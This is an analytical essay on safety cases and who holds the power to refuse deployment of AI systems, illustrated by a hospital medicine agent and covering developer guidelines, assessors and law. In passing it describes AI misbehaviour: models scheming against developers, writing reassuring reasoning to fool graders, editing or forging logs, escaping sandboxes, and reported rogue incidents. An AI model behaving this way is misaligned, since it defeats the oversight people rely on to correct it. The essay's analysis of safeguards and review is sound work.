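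Barrett and colleagues had language models make the estimates for the lowest-level claims. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates with reasons, read one another's anonymised answers and revise their own. This makes an estimate easier to reproduce and inspect than a human expert's hunch. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may only reflect a shared error. A hospital should treat the resulting figure as a guide to where the argument is weak. Barrett and colleagues' experience suggests that finding those weaknesses is most of the benefit anyway.

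### The York critique and the developers' side

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the safety case method only superficially. They start from the developers' own justification for using safety cases, which is that safety-critical industries use them. That justification no longer applies if the developers leave out what those industries actually do.

In their view, the most important omission is the record of decisions made during development, such as what to remove from the training data and whether to pursue an architecture that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. The timing matters because when OpenAI reported on GPT-6 Astra's release day that the model was harder to monitor, it was too late to choose a different design.

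Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In the cyber template, the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no intermediate argument. This omission matters because the evidence consists of plans for monitoring and response, and someone would have to explain why monitors would recognise a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. Goemans and colleagues did list defeaters for this part of the argument themselves.

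Their own example is also a sketch. Its argument about weapons of mass destruction starts from the difficulty of removing every dangerous fact from the training data. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds training in consulting written rules because refusals are unreliable, and has a named person accept the remaining risk. This clearly records who decided what, and why. But the evidence in their diagram comes from published research on such techniques, so a real developer would still need to show that the techniques had worked on its own model. Their top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which is close to the kind of claim McDermid and Kelly warned against after Nimrod.

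The best defence of the developers begins with the fact that nobody can infer much about what a model can do from how it was built. An aircraft engineer can calculate from a wing's design what load it will carry, but a developer cannot calculate from its training decisions whether a model will be able to break into a network, and often learns this only by testing the finished model. Even a perfect record of careful decisions would mostly be evidence about process, which the Ministry of Defence ranks among the weakest kinds of evidence. At the point of release, somebody can also still refuse to deploy the model. Even a late argument has some use because, as Buhl and colleagues argue, setting out the reasoning explicitly is a good way to stress-test a risk assessment.

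That is a good reason to test finished models, but not to wait until then to start the safety case. Once a company has paid for a training run, the case's author has a strong incentive to write what Kelly calls an apologetic safety case, one that defends a system already built. The author would find it much easier to answer honestly if asked before the run which result would stop a release. The York critique is persuasive on this point, whether or not it is right to appeal to the traditions of older industries, which themselves have little evidence that safety cases work.

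### Greenblatt and Clymer on what a case can achieve

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, doubts that the companies building the most powerful systems will produce convincing cases at all. His argument, from early 2025, concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. By a high-assurance case he means one that outsiders can audit and that shows a very low risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. His suggested limit is a total of about 0.25% over the lifetime of the company. If a company builds such AI within four years, he puts its chance of making the case below 20%, for these reasons:

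- The company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments. He thinks no company is likely to manage this in time, at least without crippling its own work.
- It would have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Even if the evidence turned out very favourably, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate only to about 3%. Safeguards would then have to reduce the risk roughly another twelvefold.
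- Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety research, perhaps adding the equivalent of six years. But most of that help would come from systems powerful enough to need a safety case of their own.

He also expects companies to go ahead without the safety case. Producing it would require a pause of years, and a company that paused that long would lose its place among the leaders. He thinks a relatively responsible company might even be right to continue, because it could use its AI to reduce the dangers created by less careful rivals.

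The figures are personal estimates, and the conclusion depends heavily on some of them. If 3% should be 0.3%, scheming would hardly be an obstacle, although the security problem would remain. His prediction about pauses has held up so far, since no company has yet stopped for years because it lacked a safety argument. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 and interrupted some of its training, which shows that a company will accept some delay, but it did so after failed tests and security incidents. The reasoning applies much less to the hospital, which isn't in a race, doesn't need to show anything about extinction and can keep ordering medicines by hand.

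Greenblatt also worries that researchers may start to think like advocates if their job is to argue that a model is safe. He would prefer them to report the risks they find. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. They are describing how people should write safety cases, but Greenblatt is predicting what people will do in a hurry, and the Nimrod case suggests that his prediction is more likely to be right.

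Joshua Clymer, who helped bring safety cases to AI, now expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking. Working on them led him to consider how a fault too rare to appear in tests might spread. One copy of a model might turn hostile, then pass the argument that persuaded it to the other copies. He concluded that developers may need a mixture of models that do not share the same weaknesses. Yet he thinks publishing a comprehensive case for today's systems is not worth the work, and he does not expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years.

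If Clymer is right that writing a safety case mainly benefits the people who write it, it matters a great deal who they are. The ministry bought its safety case for the Nimrod from a contractor, so whatever the writers learned did not reach the people who flew the aircraft. A hospital that had an AI model draft its case would have the same problem, however good the draft. Outsiders would also have less reason to take the document as proof, since a company may understand its system much better after writing a case and still be wrong to release it.

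### Risk cases

One proposed cure for bias is to ask for a "risk case", but the term has two meanings. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. By the definition quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, his risk case would still have been a "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues instead proposed a risk case as a second document, which would argue that the system is too dangerous. Reviewers would read it alongside the safety case, much as a court hears both sides.

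Feakins and colleagues object to this suggestion partly on the ground that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The ministry's decision was narrower than that. The government accepted 80 of the Nimrod review's 84 recommendations, at least in principle, and the new name was one of the four it turned down, according to MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). (The MAA is the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that the ministry set up in response to the review.)

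Much of what Haddon-Cave recommended survived under the old name, "safety case". He had asked for a single, concise risk case for each type of aircraft, kept up to date throughout its life. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* counted this as completed in 2012, because the regulator had issued rules for "air system safety cases". Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own the cases, but it audits them instead. None of this bears on the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, because Haddon-Cave had not recommended an opposing case.

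That proposal deserves a trial. The hospital could give two sceptical pharmacists and an engineer two weeks to write the strongest argument they can against the medicine agent. Their bias would lead them to look for the dialysis patients and the missing blood thinner, which the team that wrote the safety case had reason to overlook. They might exaggerate, and they might share a blind spot with their colleagues. A weak risk case would also prove little, because the critics may have lacked time or skill, and the burden of proof stays with the people who want to use the agent. The hospital could test the critics by planting a serious flaw in a copy of the safety case, as it plants errors among the orders, and seeing whether they find it.

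## Who reviews the case and who can refuse deployment

If the critics find the planted flaw, patients are safer only if someone then refuses to start the agent. The hospital's chief executive can refuse, but whoever decides must also understand the argument, see the evidence behind it and be able to refuse without being penalised. Independence alone is not enough. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, approved it without reading the reports.

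An approval carries information only if the reviewer would have refused a bad case. Suppose that 80% of the cases a reviewer receives are sound, and that the reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. An approved case then has about a 93% chance of being sound:

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

If pressure to launch makes the same reviewer approve 90% of the unsound cases, the figure drops to 81%, barely better than with no review.

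### Four ways to approve a system

Organisations divide the reviewing and the deciding in four main ways.

- Self-approval: the people who build or run the system decide that it is safe enough. At the hospital, this would be the project team that chose the medicine agent.
- Internal independent review: colleagues outside the project, who report to a different manager, examine the case. They may be able to veto it or only to advise.
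- External audit: people from outside check the evidence and report what they find, but the organisation still decides.
- Licensing: an outside authority must agree before the system runs, and can later withdraw its agreement, as air traffic regulators can.

An internal reviewer can be a stronger check than an external one. For example, a hospital's chief pharmacist with a veto can stop an agent that an external auditor can only criticise. But a licensing authority is more independent than the chief pharmacist, because the hospital can't dismiss it. In December 2026, AI developers relied mostly on self-approval and internal review, with some external assessment.

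### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published the most detailed account of how a developer might use safety arguments on 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear engineers do not face. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. A hospital therefore could not cite compliance with them as evidence that a finished model is safe to order medicines.

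The guidelines have three parts. The first, on technical safeguards, covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

In alignment training, developers should review training data with software and by hand, and fix tasks that reward cheating. They should track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. OpenAI also wants automated graders kept from seeing a model's chain of thought. If graders could reward or punish the reasoning, the model might learn to write reassuring reasoning while still misbehaving.

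Developers should test containment by attacking their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the new model, after analysing the safety of that test. They should also attack every service the model can access, which would have included the package manager in July. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them once they are written. This would prevent an agent from editing old logs, but not from forging output before the system records it.

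Monitors should have high recall, meaning they catch nearly all the misbehaviour they look for. High recall usually brings more false alarms, so OpenAI automatically pauses a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This rule would not have helped in June, when on-call staff responded to the alarm and let the evaluation continue.

The second part covers operations. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article by 卜, reports that another team member looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. This resembles the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, although someone on the same team knows more than an outsider and may find it harder to be blunt.

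The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run alone. Suppose that each of three leaders would recognise and refuse an unsafe run half the time, and that their judgements were independent. The chance that at least one refused would be

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

If stopping the run required a majority, the chance would be only 50%. Individual vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each leader wrongly refused 5% of safe runs, the company would lose about 14% of them. The gain in safety depends on the leaders judging independently. Three leaders who read the same summary and have the same launch date in mind could all miss the same flaw.

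One of the people with a veto may want the run to go ahead. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the leaders of a run, such as the head of research, must answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously but doesn't make them independent, so the head of safety's veto matters most.

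The other operational items cover what happens after approval. Internal oversight bodies should be able to read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. A company should have a plan to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. It should also be able to find everything it has used a misaligned model for. For instance, if the misaligned model graded another model's training, stopping it would not remove its influence on the other model.

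The third part covers serious incidents. Researchers should look for the cause in the model's training, by retraining without one ingredient or by sampling the model's responses repeatedly. While they investigate, they should update staff regularly, and staff should be able to request the original transcripts. Afterwards, the company should publish its conclusions and the changes it has made. It should also warn affected outsiders as soon as possible, which would address the week of silence between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

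The policy blog thezvi considers the list far ahead of current practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. It objects partly to the format, since a list of known risks and remedies leaves out whatever its writers failed to think of. It also argues that an attempt at misconduct should count as an incident even if a barrier stops it. That seems right, since a hospital that recorded only the orders that harmed patients would discard most of its evidence about the agent.

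OpenAI said in September that it was still putting these recommendations into effect. The recommendations include a good deal about procedures and name the roles that can refuse deployment, but published accounts of them don't include staffing levels or a training standard for the engineers who answer the alarms.

### From research to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and states that a model needs a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

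| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet | Containment and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Internal deployment | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | The model's alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring | More alignment and safety tests, and outside testing for the most capable models |
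| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards | – |

The move from research to internal use gets little public attention, but OpenAI treats it as a large change in risk because a misbehaving model could then damage the systems the company uses to build and run its models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes how testers replay past coding work with the new model before staff may use it. Employees who use the company's coding agent must normally run a tool that checks risky actions and sends them back to the user.

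For research, OpenAI has built a central "Control Room" that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. Output also stops if the Control Room fails. This is a sensible design, and OpenAI had a reason to want it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, has cited an incident in which an automatic stop failed.

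A fast switch helps only if someone decides quickly to use it. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the September DNS incident, someone started reviewing the alert promptly, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. An independent reviewer would want to know why OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts did not stop the work sooner.

The November account is less definite about who decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, "may" review decisions about a stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is clearer about the most dangerous capabilities, for which the advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The group therefore conducts an internal review without a veto.

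When Delaware's attorney general agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, one condition was that the board committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee is therefore the closest thing OpenAI has to an independent internal body that can refuse deployment. Its usefulness depends on how much its members learn and from whom, since OpenAI's leaders did not know in July what some of their staff had seen in May.

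Accounts also differ on whether the advisers have enough specialist support. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that each main risk has research leaders who report to the company's head of safety systems. Outsiders cannot settle this, but they could ask how many people now assess these risks full-time and whether any of them are also responsible for delivering a launch.

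Under the disclosure policy described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case of misalignment and ask the company to publish it. The Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about publication. This lets junior staff bypass a manager who doesn't want to hear about a problem, although they can demand only an investigation, not a halt.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

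Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has been in its third version since February 2026. Under this version, the company publishes risk reports every few months. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place, then estimates the overall risk. This makes it closer to a safety case than a list of test results would be. But a scheduled report describes models already in use, whereas the reviewer of a safety case is supposed to decide before the system is deployed.

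Version 3 also weakened the link between a bad finding and a refusal. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell short, but under version 3 a pause depends partly on what competitors are doing. The reasoning resembles Greenblatt's about responsible companies and may be correct, but the change means a reader of a risk report can't tell in advance which conclusion would stop a release.

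Anthropic has gone further on outside review of its reasoning. Its policy requires outside experts to review risk reports in some circumstances, with little or no redaction. METR had already reviewed a trial report on sabotage risk in 2025. It agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible, but criticised parts of the argument. Reviews like this are useful to a hospital's safety officer, who could not have found those weak points alone, but the reviewers have no vote on release.

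Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its framework. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, such as being able to give serious help with a cyberattack. That version extended the practice to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. An internal governance body decides whether to deploy the model. Outside reviewers have published criticisms of at least one of the company's arguments, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme.

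All three companies disclose far more about their models than about the people who work on them. Anthropic staff have been able to report breaches of its policy anonymously since 2024, and OpenAI has published response times. Only fragments of the evidence in the right-hand column of the hospital's readiness table, such as past cases in which a junior engineer stopped a run, are public, most of them in incident reports.

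### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, whereas an ordinary outside tester is given a model to test by a deadline. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

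| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models used only internally |
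| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's work directly tests a safety case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Outside evidence that one of these claims is false would do more for safety than a general assurance that OpenAI takes the problem seriously.

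Assessors have much less access than employees. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors who can meet only approved staff might miss the sort of people who noticed the first warning signs in May.

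Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessing team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Money could weaken independence too. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by thezvi, and Goodfire's main readers are the OpenAI researchers whose models it studies. Goodfire's work resembles a specialist contractor's more than an auditor's, though this does not make its findings wrong.

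OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Its protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report that. These protections are worthwhile because a reader can at least see where evidence is missing.

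A larger limitation is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out. They will study models, tests and monitors, so they could find that a monitor raises the right alarm without learning whether the engineer on duty would stop the run. None of them can refuse a release, either. Apollo's four months also span about two of the 60-day intervals between models, so part of its evidence may concern a model that customers no longer use.

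### The law in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to giving an outside authority the power to refuse deployment. Under its voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models give the Commission's AI Office a model report when they put a model on the market. The report describes the model, its safeguards and the developer's risk assessment, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Signatories also make organisational commitments that most of the companies' own documents lack. They undertake to assign responsibility for risks, give the people responsible adequate resources and maintain a healthy risk culture.

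A developer can deploy a model without waiting for approval of its report, so this is not a licensing system. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models. It can demand information, test a model, require safety measures and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to withdraw a model may be nearly as effective as the power to refuse it when harm builds up slowly, but it is much less useful if serious harm happens in the first week.

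OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies these duties. It covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal use where a model might get round oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do. If models appear 60 days apart, three could come out in six months, so changes from further training will prompt most revisions.

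American law relies more on disclosure and on action after the event. Illinois will require audits of developers from 2028. The public and the state can learn from an audit whether a company did what it claimed, but someone other than the auditor has to act on a bad result. Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who should do such checking. SB 813 originally proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits. This protection would give companies a strong reason to seek review, but also a reason to look for the most lenient reviewer. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

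Courts can also stop a company, though slowly. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and about 80 other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards. A judge who granted that request would in effect create a licensing scheme for one company, and the third parties would have no agreed standard to apply.

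In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to police themselves. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitment to independent checks.

The American rules closest to a safety case for a deployer apply to the federal government itself. M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before an agency uses such a system, it must test the system and assess its impact, someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, provide for human intervention and make sure operators have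 suitable training. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

The memorandum's rules would almost certainly cover a medicine agent in a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, so the hospital's pharmacists would need training for it. The memorandum would not require this of a private hospital running the same agent. Even where the rules apply, the reviewer, the person who accepts the risk and the officer who can waive the rules all work for the agency that wants to deploy the agent.

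| Who reviews | What they review | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders at OpenAI | The safety case for a training run | Under the September guidelines, each can veto the run. |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards for dangerous capabilities | It can only recommend; the leadership decides. |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's safety decisions | It can halt a release. |
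| Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's leadership | Their own models and safeguards | They can refuse, but no outsider can make them. |
| Embedded assessors and outside reviewers | Selected models, tests, monitors and reports | None. They can publish criticism within agreed limits. |
| European Commission | General-purpose models on the European market | It can restrict or withdraw a model after release. |
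| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Developers | None through the audit itself. |
| US federal agencies | Their own high-impact uses of AI | They must stop a non-compliant use, unless they grant a waiver. |
| The hospital's management | Its own use of an agent | It can refuse, and usually nobody else has to agree. |

### Proposals for a stronger check

Developers proposed several new checks in the autumn of 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Common standards would help, because an auditor now has to judge each developer's argument against criteria the developer chose. But a body founded by three competitors could adopt whatever all three already do. It would be more credible if deployers and safety specialists from other industries had votes, and if members had agreed beforehand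 to hold back any model that failed to meet the standards.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation on how fast companies develop the most advanced systems. Legislation could bind companies that decline to join a voluntary scheme, so a careful developer would lose less by waiting. It would also need an authority that can judge the evidence, but most people with the skills work for the companies.

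Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with a different scheme, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Infocom, a Greek news site. They propose that a company prove its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor the models. They argue that even a model with the right aims could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

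This has the form of a safety case with a decision attached, and it puts the burden of proof in the right place. The difficulty is in measuring the threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

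A model that gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. It takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, so a company would be unlikely to pass a threshold unexpectedly.

A model's perplexity depends on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that they don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. A perplexity threshold also applies only to the model. A model would have the same perplexity whether it drafted orders for a doctor or placed them itself, so reaching the threshold could trigger a review of the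 developer but would provide no information about the hospital.

Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play. Without an answer, companies would approve their own deployments against a published standard. That would still be an improvement if a company had to publish its argument before crossing a threshold, because critics could challenge the argument while deployment could still be refused.

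The usual objections to any of this are cost and delay. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays". In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and Anthropic has separately delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. These are real burdens for companies in a race, but the pauses show that a developer can wait for weeks and stay in business. Delay can also harm patients if the delayed system would have prevented mistakes, so a regulator should count the benefits it postpones.

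Secrecy is harder to deal with because some of the evidence would help an attacker. For example, a full description of how a monitor works would show people how to avoid it. That justifies putting such details in a private annex for a few vetted reviewers, but it is a poor reason to withhold the main argument from the public. When only the company and the reviewers it chose can see the evidence, the public has to trust those reviewers, so their independence matters more when less is published.

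### Nobody has to approve the hospital

Nearly all of these arrangements concern developers. When a hospital, bank or shipping company deploys an agent, its own management usually makes the decision under whatever rules already apply in its sector, as English hospitals do with health software.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy at the start, name the people responsible, set points at which a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and train the staff who work with it. It also warns about automation bias in human reviewers. A hospital that followed the framework carefully would produce much of the organisational evidence that a safety case needs. But the framework is voluntary, and a hospital that skipped the training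 would not have to report it.

Graded rules like those for drones would suit deployers better than licensing every agent, which would be excessive. Only agents whose mistakes could kill someone would need outside approval. If an authority also had to approve every booking assistant, it would either take years or stop reading the applications.

Hospitals could also share much of the expense. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside review costs £200,000, with £150,000 spent on reviewing the model and harness and £50,000 on reviewing the hospital's own staff and procedures. If 200 hospitals each bought a complete review, they would spend £40 million. If they shared the first part and paid separately only for the second, they would spend about £10.2 million. The shared part would have to be repeated for each new model. Each hospital would still need its own review of staff and procedures,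 because one hospital's pharmacists may catch errors at a different rate from another's, however well the model performs at both.

A hospital can give someone the power to refuse deployment before a regulator requires it. It could ask the clinical safety officer of another hospital to review the case, give that officer a written right to stop the launch, and promise to publish the reasons if the chief executive overrules the decision. The officer would not depend on the project for a salary or promotion and would know how a busy pharmacy works. The two hospitals should not review each other's agents, because each would then have a reason to be lenient.
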